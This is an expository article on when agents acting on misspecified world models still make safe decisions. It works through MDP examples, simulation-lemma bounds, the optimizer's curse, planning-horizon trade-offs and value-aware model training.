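# When misspecified world models still yield safe decisions and when they do not

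## What it means for a world model to be wrong and a decision to be safe

A world model is whatever an agent uses to predict what follows from its actions. Examples include the street map inside a navigation program and a neural network that generates the next few seconds of a robot's camera feed. An agent can use such a model to compare actions before trying any of them, which matters when trying them is slow, expensive or dangerous. But the model's predictions are always wrong somewhere. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) quotes the statistician George Box, who granted that all models are wrong and told scientists to look for what is "importantly wrong" instead of worrying about mice "when there are tigers abroad".

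Researchers in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards), control engineering, economics and the theory of rational agents have all asked when an agent can act on a wrong model without coming to harm. They define "wrong" and "safe" differently, so their answers can look contradictory.

### A car and its owner

Most of the theory starts from the Markov decision process (MDP). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines an MDP by its states, actions, rewards, starting distribution and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for every current state and action. "Markov" means that those chances depend only on the current state and action.

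An ageing car, for example, either runs or is broken in any given month. If it runs, the owner can drive on or pay for a service first. A month of driving is worth €100 to the owner and a service costs €20, so the reward is 100 without a service and 80 with one. Without a service, the car has a 10% chance of being broken the next month; a service reduces that chance to 2%. A broken car spends a month in the workshop at a cost of €300 and then runs again.

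A policy is a rule that fixes which action to take in each state or after each history. "Always service" is one policy and "never service" is another. The value of a policy is the expected total reward from a state onward. Since that total could grow without end, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks each reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9 a month, €100 a year from now counts as €28, and all the weights together add up to 1/(1 − γ), or ten months' worth of reward. For an owner who always services, a running car has a value V that satisfies

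V = 80 + 0.9 × [0.98 × V + 0.02 × (−300 + 0.9 × V)].

The 80 is this month's reward, and the terms in brackets cover next month's two possibilities. Solving the equation gives about €733. The same calculation for never servicing gives €670, so an owner who never services has a loss of €63. The loss is the true value of the best policy minus the true value of the policy chosen.

A real agent has only estimates of the 10% and the 2%. Its single best-estimate model is called its nominal model, and planning as if that model were exactly true is called certainty equivalence.

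The rewards are correct here and in what follows. The euro figures measure what the owner cares about, and only the predictions can be wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes the same distinction. It studies "model exploitation", in which the reward is right but the transition model ranks two policies in the reverse of their true order. Reward hacking is the opposite case, with the right transitions and a wrong reward. The paper turns any instance of exploitation into an instance of reward hacking by constructing a suitable wrong reward, and gives an example where the reverse construction is impossible.

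### How an agent uses the model

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three uses of world models, each of which exposes the agent to model error differently.

An agent can use the model to plan when it makes a decision, comparing candidate sequences of actions and taking the one with the best predicted outcome. This search is hazardous because it favours actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. The survey describes a hypothetical robot near an obstacle that has dropped out of view. If the robot's internal state no longer includes the obstacle, the model predicts a clear path and the planner picks it.

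An agent can also learn from experience generated by its world model. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first trained their agent, Dreamer 4, on recordings of the video game Minecraft, then improved its policy on trajectories generated by its own world model. It became the first agent to obtain diamonds, a task of more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without interacting with the game during training. Part of the motive was safety, since running a partially trained robot in the physical world is often unsafe. A policy trained this way need not use the model when it acts, but it can retain the model's biases, and repairing the model afterwards does not correct the policy until it is retrained.

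The remaining use of a world model is to evaluate actions or policies that come from elsewhere. Jeon and Ye (2026), in *RoboWorld*, scored robot policies inside a video world model and found a correlation of 0.989 with their scores in real-world evaluation. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) tested for dangerous behaviour. In the simulation, a robot told to grab a red block quickly moved its gripper into contact with a human hand, and the researchers then saw the predicted unsafe behaviours in trials with real props. This is good evidence against false alarms, but it doesn't show how many dangers such a simulator misses. Those misses cause the harm when a simulator is used to approve actions, because unsafe actions are then allowed to go ahead.

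### Four ways of being wrong

The simplest fault is a wrong number in a model that otherwise has the correct form. The owner's model has the right states and actions but puts the risk of driving on at 5% instead of 10%. The owner can correct the number by keeping records. After 100 unserviced months, the observed breakdown rate will typically be within about three percentage points of the truth, and after 10,000 months, within about a third of a point.

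Now suppose that the car rattles in one month out of four, at random, and that the risk of a breakdown depends on the rattle:

| | Drive on | Service first |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet month | 2% | 1% |
| Rattling month | 34% | 5% |
| Average over all months | 10% | 2% |

The owner services the car only when it rattles, and keeps a logbook that records services but not rattles. In the logbook, breakdowns follow 5% of the months with a service and 2% of the months without one. A model fitted to these records therefore predicts that servicing more than doubles the risk of a breakdown, although servicing actually cuts it to a fifth on average. An agent that plans with this model never services the car, and gets a value of €670 when it expected €929. More records of the same kind would only make the misleading estimates of 5% and 2% more precise.

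Hidden confounding occurs when a factor missing from the data influences both the action and the outcome. In *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023) give the example of medical records, where a doctor may have acted on how a patient looked without anyone recording it. They separate statistical error, which shrinks as data accumulate, from structural bias, which does not depend on the amount of data. A missing variable can also cause error without confounding. For linear regression, *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Supervised Learning* (2022) compares a learner whose initial beliefs are centred in the wrong place with one that lacks a relevant feature. Enough data corrects the misplaced beliefs, but the missing feature leaves an error that never goes away.

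A model can also include every relevant variable and still be wrong if no model in its class matches the truth. Suppose the owner records monthly mileage, and in every candidate model breakdown risk rises linearly with mileage. If the true risk is flat up to 2,000 kilometres and then jumps, fitting the data will give the owner the best straight line, which overestimates the risk in some months and underestimates it in others.

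Economists have more precise terms for these differences. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) uses "risk" for uncertainty about outcomes under one fully specified model, "ambiguity" for uncertainty about which model in a set is correct when one of them is, and "misspecification" for the possibility that the truth lies outside the set. By these definitions, the missing rattle and the straight line are cases of misspecification, but the 5% that should be 10% is not. An agent often cannot tell from its own predictions which of these problems it has.

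An agent can also settle on a wrong model when the correct one is among the candidates, because the data may not distinguish between them. Suppose the logbook now has its missing column, but the owner has never driven on through a rattle, so it has no entries for that case. A model that puts the risk there at 34% and a model that puts it at 3% fit the logbook equally well. They recommend different policies, and an agent that relies on the 3% model will stop servicing altogether. Pace and colleagues construct a pair of "worlds" like this, which generate identical data but have different best actions, and show that this kind of uncertainty remains even with infinite data. The agent's own behaviour can also prevent it from discovering the error. In what game theorists call a self-confirming equilibrium, as Formenti describes it, each player acts on beliefs that the feedback from equilibrium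 play never contradicts. For example, an owner convinced that every rattle means ruin will service every time, and so will never see what happens without servicing.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on turn-by-turn taxi directions through Manhattan. A network trained only on shortest routes gave valid directions 99% of the time. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, that fell to 69%, and replacing 10% lowered it to 8%. A network trained on random walks, which covered almost all of the map, stayed at 100% with 10% of turns replaced. Vafa and colleagues still concluded that this network had no coherent map. But *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) found that its internal features gave the exact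 set of legal moves for 99.4% of intersections. Its errors came from losing track of its own position rather than from a bad map, and they occurred mostly late in a ride when it was still far from the goal, a situation its training almost never included.

Similarly, a transformer can predict planetary orbits well whether or not it has learned a Newtonian model. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer that predicted orbits accurately, but when they adapted it to predict forces, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) got a Newtonian model out of a transformer by cutting its context, the past data it works from, to a length of two.

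More data of the same kind corrects a model only when its error is a wrong number. Data from a given way of behaving favour the candidate models that best predict the results of that behaviour. If the true model is among the candidates and the data can distinguish it from the rest, the agent will eventually settle on it. If the true model is absent, the agent will settle on the best of the wrong ones, and if several models agree about everything the agent does, the data will never separate them. Those cases require different data or different candidates, such as a column for rattles, a family of curves that includes jumps, or a month of driving on despite the noise. A cautious owner may refuse to try the last of these.

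### Three standards of safety

"Safe" has at least three meanings in this literature, and a guarantee for one is not a guarantee for another.

- Small loss: the true value of the chosen policy falls short of the best policy's by no more than a stated amount. Grand-Clément calls such a policy ε-optimal, with ε for the amount.
- Never worse than a reference policy: the true value of the chosen policy is at least that of a known, acceptable way of acting, such as a hospital's current treatment protocol. When the choice rests on a random sample of data, this promise too usually comes with a probability attached.
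- A hard limit kept with a stated probability: someone names the forbidden states, a period of time and a number, and the chance of entering a forbidden state within that period must stay below that number.

The car example can show how they differ. Suppose the reference policy is the current owner's habit of servicing the car when it rattles. Suppose also that a relative depends on the car for hospital visits, so the owner requires at least a 75% chance of going a year without a breakdown.

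| Policy | True value | Chance of a year without a breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Service when it rattles | €855 | 72% |
| Always service | €733 | 78% |
| Never service | €670 | 28% |

Servicing on a rattle is the best policy available, so its loss is zero. It is also the reference policy, so it cannot be worse than the reference, but it fails the hard limit. Always servicing keeps the limit but is €122 worse than the reference. A policy's loss depends on which policies it is compared with. An agent that cannot hear the rattle can do no better than always servicing, so the loss is zero when the comparison includes only policies open to that agent.

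Stating the limit separately from the reward keeps the requirement independent of the model, although checking it still depends on the model. The limit would be redundant if the reward already included the hospital visits, as a correct reward arguably should, because a large enough penalty for breakdowns would make monthly servicing the best policy. In this example, the cost of a breakdown would have to rise from €300 to about €2,200. But that figure follows from the difference between a 2% and a 1% risk in quiet months, so an agent whose model has that difference wrong will also set the penalty wrong.

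### The question, stated precisely

M denotes the true environment and M̂ the agent's nominal model. A decision rule turns M̂, together with whatever the agent knows about M̂'s reliability, into a policy. Examples include certainty equivalence and planning for the worst case over a set of models. All three standards concern how the policy performs in M, but the agent can compute only with M̂. The question is therefore which combinations of decision rule, kind of environment, and relation between M̂ and M allow each standard to hold.

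A model's accuracy does not determine whether the decisions based on it are safe. An agent that cannot hear the rattle and plans by certainty equivalence stops servicing and loses €63 if the risk of driving on is 5% in its model instead of the true 10%. If the risk in its model is 30%, the error is four times as large, but the agent keeps servicing and loses nothing. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) compares two models of a small grid game whose total prediction errors differed by 1%. The same planner reached the goal 97% of the time with one model and 37% with the other. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2023) identifies conditions under which basic learning algorithms find the best policy even though their models of reward are badly misspecified.

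Competence does not guarantee safe decisions either. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an approximately correct model of its environment's transitions. But their bound allows very large relative errors for improbable transitions, and an imperfect agent may not have learned some rare transitions at all. Such errors are often tolerable when the goal is average reward, but they can matter more for a hard limit, which usually concerns events that are supposed to be rare.

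## How much a given model error can cost

The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, uses the error in a model's one-step predictions to put an upper bound on the loss from acting on them. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, credit it to Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, who in 2002 used it to relate the error in a policy's estimated value to the number of times the agent had tried each action. The bound holds for every MDP, including the worst cases, so it is often far above the actual loss.

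### From one step to the whole future

Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. For a given state and action, the model's total variation error is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the true environment assign to the same event in the next step. For example, if the model of the car puts the risk of driving on at 5% when the true risk is 10%, its error for that action is 0.05. The lemma requires this error to be at most e for every state and action.

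Now fix a policy, and write V for its true value and V̂ for its value in the model. Either value equals the reward in the current state s plus γ times the average value of the next state. The rewards are the same in both, so they cancel in the difference:

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ × [average of V under the true probabilities − average of V̂ under the model's probabilities].

These two averages use different values and different probabilities. Adding and subtracting a third average, of V under the model's probabilities, separates the two differences.

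- Going from the first average to the third changes only the probabilities. No value is below 0 or above 1/(1 − γ), the worth of earning 1 forever. Since the probabilities disagree about at most e, the average moves by at most e/(1 − γ).
- Going from the third to the second changes only the values. The average moves by at most D, where D is the largest gap between V and V̂ in any state.

In the state where the gap is largest, therefore, D ≤ γ × [e/(1 − γ) + D]. Solving for D gives the lemma:

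D ≤ γe/(1 − γ)².

The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that count. For the car, it was ten months. The possible error grows with the square of the horizon because one wrong transition can affect every later step, and the model can get a transition wrong at every step. Doubling the horizon therefore roughly quadruples the possible error. A wrong reward would do less harm because its error grows only in proportion to the horizon, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out.

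An agent that plans by certainty equivalence picks the policy with the highest value in the model. The model's value for the best policy may be too low by up to D, and its value for the chosen policy may be too high by up to D. The chosen policy's true value is therefore at most 2D, or 2γe/(1 − γ)², below that of the best policy.

### A machine that fails once in a thousand steps

Suppose a machine earns 1 per step and never fails in the agent's model. In reality, it has a 0.001 probability of failing permanently at each step, after which it earns nothing. With γ = 0.99, the machine's value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in the model, but its true value is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999), or about 91. The lemma bounds the error in value at 0.99 × 0.001/0.01² = 9.9, and the actual error is about 9.0.

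The difference between 9.9 and 9.0 is slack in the proof, which Lobel and Parr removed. The simple proof adds a fresh error of e at every step, so after enough steps it has misplaced more than 100% of the probability. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the two predicted distributions, meaning the probability on which they agree. The overlap starts at 1, and each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − e of it, so after t steps at least (1 − e)ᵗ is left. The agent earns the same on the overlapping part in both worlds, and can earn at most 1 per step more on the rest. Adding up the discounted steps gives

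D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e)).

For the machine, this comes to exactly 9.0, the difference between the two values. Lobel and Parr prove that nobody can improve the formula, using the same machine with the roles swapped, so that it fails in the model and runs forever in reality.

A misjudgement of 9% looks tolerable even though the machine's chance of failing within 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and zero in the model. Discounting explains most of this contrast, since at γ = 0.99 a reward 1,000 steps away counts for less than a ten-thousandth of an immediate one. If all 1,000 steps counted equally, the machine would earn 632 on average, compared with 1,000 in the model.

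The loss can be even smaller. For example, the agent might have a second, slower machine that earns 0.91 per step and never fails, in the model or in reality. The slower machine's value is 91.00, and the fast machine's true value is 90.99. The agent picks the fast machine because it is worth 100 in the agent's model, and loses 0.01. This decision is nearly perfect if judged by the size of the loss but disastrous if judged by a hard limit, because the agent has given up a machine that cannot fail for one that will probably fail within 1,000 steps.

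For the hard standard, the overlap argument also shows that the model's estimate of the chance of a permanent failure over T steps can be off by at most 1 − (1 − e)ᵀ. To be sure that a plan with no risk in the model has a true risk below 1% over 1,000 steps, the engineer needs an e of about one in 100,000, a hundred times smaller than the error that reduced the value by 9%.

### When the bound is too loose to use

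No policy can lose more than 100 when γ = 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Both versions of the bound approach or pass that figure quickly:

| One-step error e | Misjudgement, simple bound | Misjudgement, tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 91 |

The limit on loss is twice these figures, so even the tight bound gives no useful guarantee at an error of one percentage point. As a rule of thumb, the bound is informative only when e times the effective horizon is well below 1.

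Few agents can show that they meet that condition. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how many observations suffice to certify a given e everywhere at once. By this formula, certifying an e of 0.001 with 95% confidence in a toy world with 16 states and four actions would take about ten million observations of each action in each state. The formula is conservative, but a robot or web agent has far more than 16 states.

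The bound can also be loose when e is known exactly. In the version of the car without the rattle, the value of never servicing is €828 under the model with the 5% risk, but the true value is €670, so the model is off by €158. Rewards there range over €400, and with γ = 0.9 the simple bound is €1,800. It is so much larger because the lemma covers the case where a breakdown loses everything, whereas here a breakdown costs the owner a month in the workshop. In the model, a running car is worth only €383 more than a broken one. Misplacing 5% of the probability therefore produces an error of about €17 per running month, which adds up to €158 over the owner's 9.2 discounted running months.

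Zhu and colleagues prove a bound that multiplies the total variation error at each step by the difference between the highest and lowest values in the model, then averages over the states the policy visits in the real environment. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) has a related bound that averages over the states the policy visits inside the model. Averaging makes the bound much tighter when the model is inaccurate only in states the policy rarely visits. But engineers usually measure the error on data from an older policy, and the new policy visits different states, so the measured average may not apply to it.

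Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, bound the effect of that shift. Their bound adds the average model error under the old policy to a penalty for how far the new policy's choices differ from the old one's. With γ = 0.99, a new policy that differs in 1% of its choices incurs a penalty of about 400, even if the model was flawless on the old data. The largest possible value is only 100, so the bound is correct but too loose to use for approving a policy.

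Total variation error is the wrong measure for models that predict a single exact outcome. If a model's prediction of a robot arm's position is off by one millimetre, the predicted and true distributions don't overlap, so e is 1, just as it would be if the arm had ended up across the room. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) gives a version of the lemma for such models that measures error as a distance. It holds only if γ × L × (1 + K) is below 1, where L measures how much the environment can stretch small differences between states and K measures how strongly the policy reacts to them. With γ = 0.99 and K = 0.5, L must be below about 0.67, so the environment must shrink the gap between nearby trajectories by about a third at every step. Many physical systems don't do this without a controller. This version also assumes that every reaction of the policy adds error, although good feedback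 often corrects errors.

A better proof cannot tighten a bound that depends only on e and γ, because the failing machine attains it. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements have to come from how the model is trained. The bounds still show that, when errors are small, possible damage grows in proportion to the error and to the square of the horizon. An engineer can use this relationship without believing the euro figure.

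### The margin between actions

An agent can choose the best action even if its model gets the actions' values wrong. The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the next best. If the model's estimate of every action's value is off by less than half this gap, the best action still ranks first and the loss is zero, because the errors can't lower its estimate and raise another action's by enough to close the gap.

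In the car example, an owner who plans with the model keeps servicing the car as long as the model estimates more than about an 8% risk from driving on. An error changes this decision only if it pushes the estimate below that threshold.

An owner who skips a single service and then returns to the best policy loses about €7. But an owner who relies on a wrong model skips the service every month, and the losses add up to €63, the difference between always servicing and never servicing. So a wrong choice in a near tie does little harm only if the agent faces that choice rarely, or if the gap between the options is still small when multiplied by 1/(1 − γ).

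Two options with nearly equal values in the model can also have very different true values. Suppose that one machine earns 1 per step and never fails, but the model gives it a failure probability of 0.001 per step. A second machine earns 0.91 per step and has a true failure probability of 0.001 per step, but the model treats it as never failing. Their values in the model are 90.99 and 91.00, so the agent chooses the second. Their true values are 100 and 82.8, so the agent loses 17.2. This loss is close to the tight limit of 18.0, so the factor of two in the loss bound is not just an artefact of the proof.

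An agent can protect itself by comparing the predicted gap between two actions with what it knows about its model's error. If the model rates one action above another by more than twice its largest possible error in valuing either, that action is truly better. Zhu and colleagues tested a rule of this kind in small simulated worlds with 16 states, where a learned model proposed replacing a standard action with another. The agent accepted a proposal only if the predicted gain exceeded a bound on the error. Over 11,520 proposals, the share of harmful changes fell from 5.10% to 0.30%. The number of observations needed to confirm an advantage grows with the inverse square of its size, so halving the advantage quadruples the data needed. Near ties therefore take the most data to settle, which is often least worthwhile if average reward is all that matters.

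### Why a planner finds the errors

The lemma limits the error in a model's value estimate for any one policy. Overestimates and underestimates may cancel out if the policy is chosen in advance, but a planner's search tends to select policies whose value the model overestimates.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their simplest example, in which several options have the same true value and the estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of two exceeds the true value by 0.56 on average, the highest of three by 0.85 and the highest of ten by 1.54. With a thousand options the average overestimate is about 3.2, and planners often compare thousands of action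 sequences.

The effect does not depend on normal errors or equal options, as a two-line proof by Ben-Haim shows. The winner's estimate minus its true value is at least the winner's estimate minus the best option's true value, because no option is truly better than the best. This second difference is at least the best option's estimate minus its true value, because the winner has the highest estimate. When estimates are unbiased, the last difference averages zero, so the winner's estimate minus its true value averages zero or more.

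A planner can overestimate the option it chooses without losing anything by choosing it. When ten options are equally good, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 1.54 on average, but no other choice would have been better. How the overestimate relates to the loss depends on the gap between the options' true values. Smith and Winkler also looked at three options whose true values are evenly spaced. The table uses the figures in their *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which replaced overestimates that were too small in the original paper. The last column follows from their figures, since a wrong choice loses at least one gap.

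| Gap between neighbouring options | Average overestimate of the winner | Chance of choosing the best | Average loss, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% | 0.06 |

Expected loss is largest when the difference in value between two actions is about as large as the model's typical error. Smaller differences lead to frequent mistakes that each lose little, and mistakes become rare as the difference grows.

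Assuming that a model's errors are independent across plans is pessimistic. A robot model that has the floor's friction wrong may misjudge all plans by a similar amount and still rank them correctly. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, each equally likely to be overestimated or underestimated. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate is too high 75% of the time, but if the errors are always identical, it is right on average. The errors to worry about are therefore those that favour particular plans. A learned model tends to make such errors where it has seen little data, and a planner that searches widely will reach those places.

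More data reduces the errors, but the estimated cost of the plan that looks best in the model may never become a reliable upper limit on its true cost. Ramani (2026), in *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces*, studies certainty equivalence, or planning as if the estimated model were correct, with a model built from sample frequencies. He gives an example in which, if the required confidence is high enough, no finite sample size is enough for the plan's cost in the model to be an upper limit on its true cost with that confidence.

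Smith and Winkler propose pulling each estimate towards a prior expectation, with noisier estimates pulled further. If all estimates are equally noisy and share a prior, this corrects the disappointment but does not change the choice. If some are noisier than others, it can change the choice by lowering the estimates for plans that look good on little evidence. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the probability distributions. This is a serious objection for a large neural network, because nobody knows the size of its errors in unfamiliar states.

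### Planning less far ahead

Because the bound grows with the square of the horizon, an agent with a poor model can do better by planning less far ahead. It then ignores some real consequences of its actions, but also the predictions most likely to be wrong.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, separated the discount factor that defines the task from the one the planner uses. Their bound on loss is the sum of two terms. The first is the loss from short-sightedness, which falls to zero as the planner's discount factor rises to the true one. The second is the loss from estimation error, which rises with the planner's discount factor and shrinks with more data. The sum is smallest at an intermediate discount factor, and the best horizon gets longer as data accumulate.

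They explain this as a form of overfitting. A planner with a discount factor of 0 considers only the immediate reward, so (barring ties) just one policy can be optimal, whatever the transition model. As the factor approaches 1, many policies can be optimal under some transition model, including at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies when there are ten states and two actions. Errors in the model can therefore change the decision in many more ways when the horizon is long.

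Jiang and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 randomly generated MDPs of that size, with a true discount factor of 0.99 and models estimated from 5 to 50 short trajectories. Loss was lowest at an intermediate discount factor, which rose with the amount of data but stayed well below 0.99 on average. Cross-validation can select a factor without knowledge of the true MDP, by planning on one part of the data and scoring the plan on a model built from the rest. In their tests it performed nearly as well as the best fixed factor at every sample size, though the scores can be biased when there is little data.

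Short-sighted agents do well in these random worlds because each action leads to one of five states picked at random, so the effects of a choice fade quickly. When a task has a distant goal and no reward along the way, a short-sighted agent cannot plan toward the reward, and *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) calls an artificially low discount factor infeasible for such tasks.

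Janner and colleagues shortened the model's predictions while still having the agent account for later rewards. A rollout is a sequence of states and rewards that the agent generates by repeatedly applying its model to the model's own predictions. They started many short rollouts from states the agent had visited in the real environment, and trained the policy on these together with a learned estimate of the value of everything after each rollout. Errors then have only a few steps to compound over.

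The first bound in "When to Trust Your Model" is best when the rollout length is zero, which means never using the model. It assumes that the model's error grows as fast as the policy changes. In the paper's experiments, the error grew more slowly than that, and more slowly still with more training data. With the measured rate in place of the worst case, the bound favours short rollouts over none, provided the model's error is low enough.

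The experimental results were consistent with this. On a simulated four-legged robot, the method performed as well after 300,000 steps as a leading model-free algorithm did after 3 million. On a one-legged hopping robot, rollouts that grew from 1 to 15 steps during training worked best, and single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were fairly accurate but gave worse policies, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from. The policies also did not appear to exploit the model. Across tasks, returns in the model tended to be lower than real returns, whereas the optimizer's curse would suggest they should be higher.

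Later work suggests that the need for short rollouts was largely a limitation of the models of 2019. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares models that predict one step at a time with a diffusion model that predicts a whole sequence at once. On most tasks, performance with the one-step models peaked at horizons of one or two, while the sequence model still performed well at 31. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) has the model predict the result of several actions together. At rollout lengths of 50 and 100, chunks of ten actions gave smaller errors and better policies than single actions. Chunks of 25 reduced the error further but didn't improve the policy, because there were too many possible chunks to learn about. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) suggests that longer rollouts can be useful in robot tasks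 that reward only success, because they are more likely to reach the success that the agent has to learn from.

Shortening rollouts also has a drawback. Where a rollout stops, the agent relies on a learned value estimate, which may never have been trained on the state reached. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) reports that, for agents that learn from a fixed dataset, this problem leads to large overestimates even when the model is perfect. With γ = 0.99, the value estimate keeps 95% of its weight after a 5-step rollout and 37% after a 100-step one. The paper therefore recommends the longest reliable rollouts, stopping each when the model's uncertainty gets too high. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) likewise adapts the method of Janner and colleagues to where the model seems reliable.

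Agents that search for a plan at every step still do best with moderate horizons in at least some tests. *HaM-World* (2026) varied only the planning horizon of a trained agent on four control tasks, and the best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on each. At 20 steps, returns on three of the four tasks were 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the agent's usual horizon of 6. This agent replans from a real observation after each action, so it has little need for accurate predictions 20 steps ahead.

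Long plans can also fail because the planner uses a poor measure of distance to the goal. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), a planner's success rate fell from 94% to 26% when the goal moved from 25 to 100 steps away. With a measure trained to reflect how reachable the goal was, the success rate was 98% at both distances. But with another trained model, whose predictions drifted further from real states, the new measure led to success only 34% of the time, against 70% for a simpler one. An engineer who sees long plans fail should check what the planner is optimising before shortening its horizon, and should expect the best measure to depend on the model.

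Neither a lower discount factor nor shorter rollouts help with the failing machine. Even with a perfect model, a planner with a discount factor of 0.9 will prefer a machine that earns 1 and fails with probability 0.001 to one that earns 0.95 and never fails, because it values them at 9.9 and 9.5. At the true factor of 0.99 they are worth 91 and 95, so the short horizon alone causes the loss. Short rollouts don't help because a model that omits the failure is already wrong at the first step. Looking less far ahead protects an agent from errors that build up over time, so it needs a different defence against a rare and permanent harm that is missing from its model.

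## Which errors matter to the decision

Most world models learn by maximising likelihood. For each recorded step from a state s through an action a to a next state s′, training raises the probability that the model M̂ gives to s′:

maximise the average of log M̂(s′ | s, a) over the recorded steps.

*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) traces the justification for maximum-likelihood training to the simulation lemma, which implies that an agent loses little reward by planning with a model whose errors are small enough everywhere. The likelihood objective doesn't include the reward, the value function or the planner. This omission is harmless if the model can become accurate everywhere. If it can't, because it is too small or because no candidate model matches the truth, some errors will remain after training,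 and which ones remain won't depend on what the agent will do with the model.

### Better predictions, worse control

Lambert, Amos and colleagues named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and measured it on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged "half cheetah" run. They trained 1,000 models for the cart and 2,400 for the cheetah, then scored each model by the likelihood it assigned to three kinds of data and by the reward a planner earned with it. On data from expert runs, models with higher likelihood tended to earn more reward. On data spread over the full range of states, there was no clear trend. For the cart, prediction error on held-out data was still falling after 500 passes through the data, although reward had peaked earlier and then declined.

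They also searched for a bad model. They started with a cart model with which the planner earned a reward of 176, then adjusted only the network's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to reduce the reward, with a large penalty for any drop in likelihood. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. A model can therefore have a good likelihood score even though the agent loses almost half its reward by planning with it. This search doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model, and the scatter among the thousands of ordinary models is better evidence on that.

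As a remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to training data near the best trajectory. This helped when data were scarce. But models trained only on points very close to that trajectory did worse, because a real controller strays from it into states that the training data didn't cover. The method also requires knowing the best trajectory in advance, and finding that trajectory is the main reason the agent needs a model.

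### Training a model to get values right

Wei and colleagues found 46 papers with remedies. Some remedies correct for the difference between the data and what the new policy will encounter, some derive the model and the policy from a single inference problem, and some pass the error in the final decision back through the planner to the model. The largest group trains the model to predict values correctly.

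Amir-massoud Farahmand and colleagues began this line of work in 2017 with value-aware model learning. An iterative version followed in 2018. It takes the agent's current value estimate V and, as Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) write it in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, minimises

(average of V(s′) under the model − average of V(s′) in the true environment)²

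over the states and actions in the data. Likelihood compares two whole distributions, but this objective compares two numbers. It ignores any error that leaves the average value of the next state unchanged.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a definition. Choose a set of policies and a set of functions v that assign a number to each state. A model is value equivalent to the environment if

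expected reward + γ × average of v(s′)

is the same in both, for every chosen policy, every chosen function and every current state. The training loss adds up the differences. It ignores everything that the chosen policies and functions cannot detect.

The size of that blind spot depends on the number of functions. With ten states and two actions, a transition model has 180 free numbers, nine for each of the 20 pairs of state and action. Getting the average of one value function right for every pair fixes up to 20 of them and leaves at least 160 free. Nine sufficiently different functions fix all 180. Grimm and colleagues prove in general that as the sets grow, fewer models qualify, until only the true model is left, or none if the true model isn't a candidate.

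Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, then did away with the choice of functions. A model is properly value equivalent for a set of policies if

value of the policy in the model = value of the policy in the environment

for every policy in the set and every starting state. Many models can meet this condition even when the set contains all policies, because they may predict anything at all about features that affect no policy's value, such as the background of an image. If the condition holds for every deterministic policy, the best policy in the model is also the best in the environment. Leaving out a single policy can break this guarantee, since the missing policy may be the only optimal one and the model may undervalue it.

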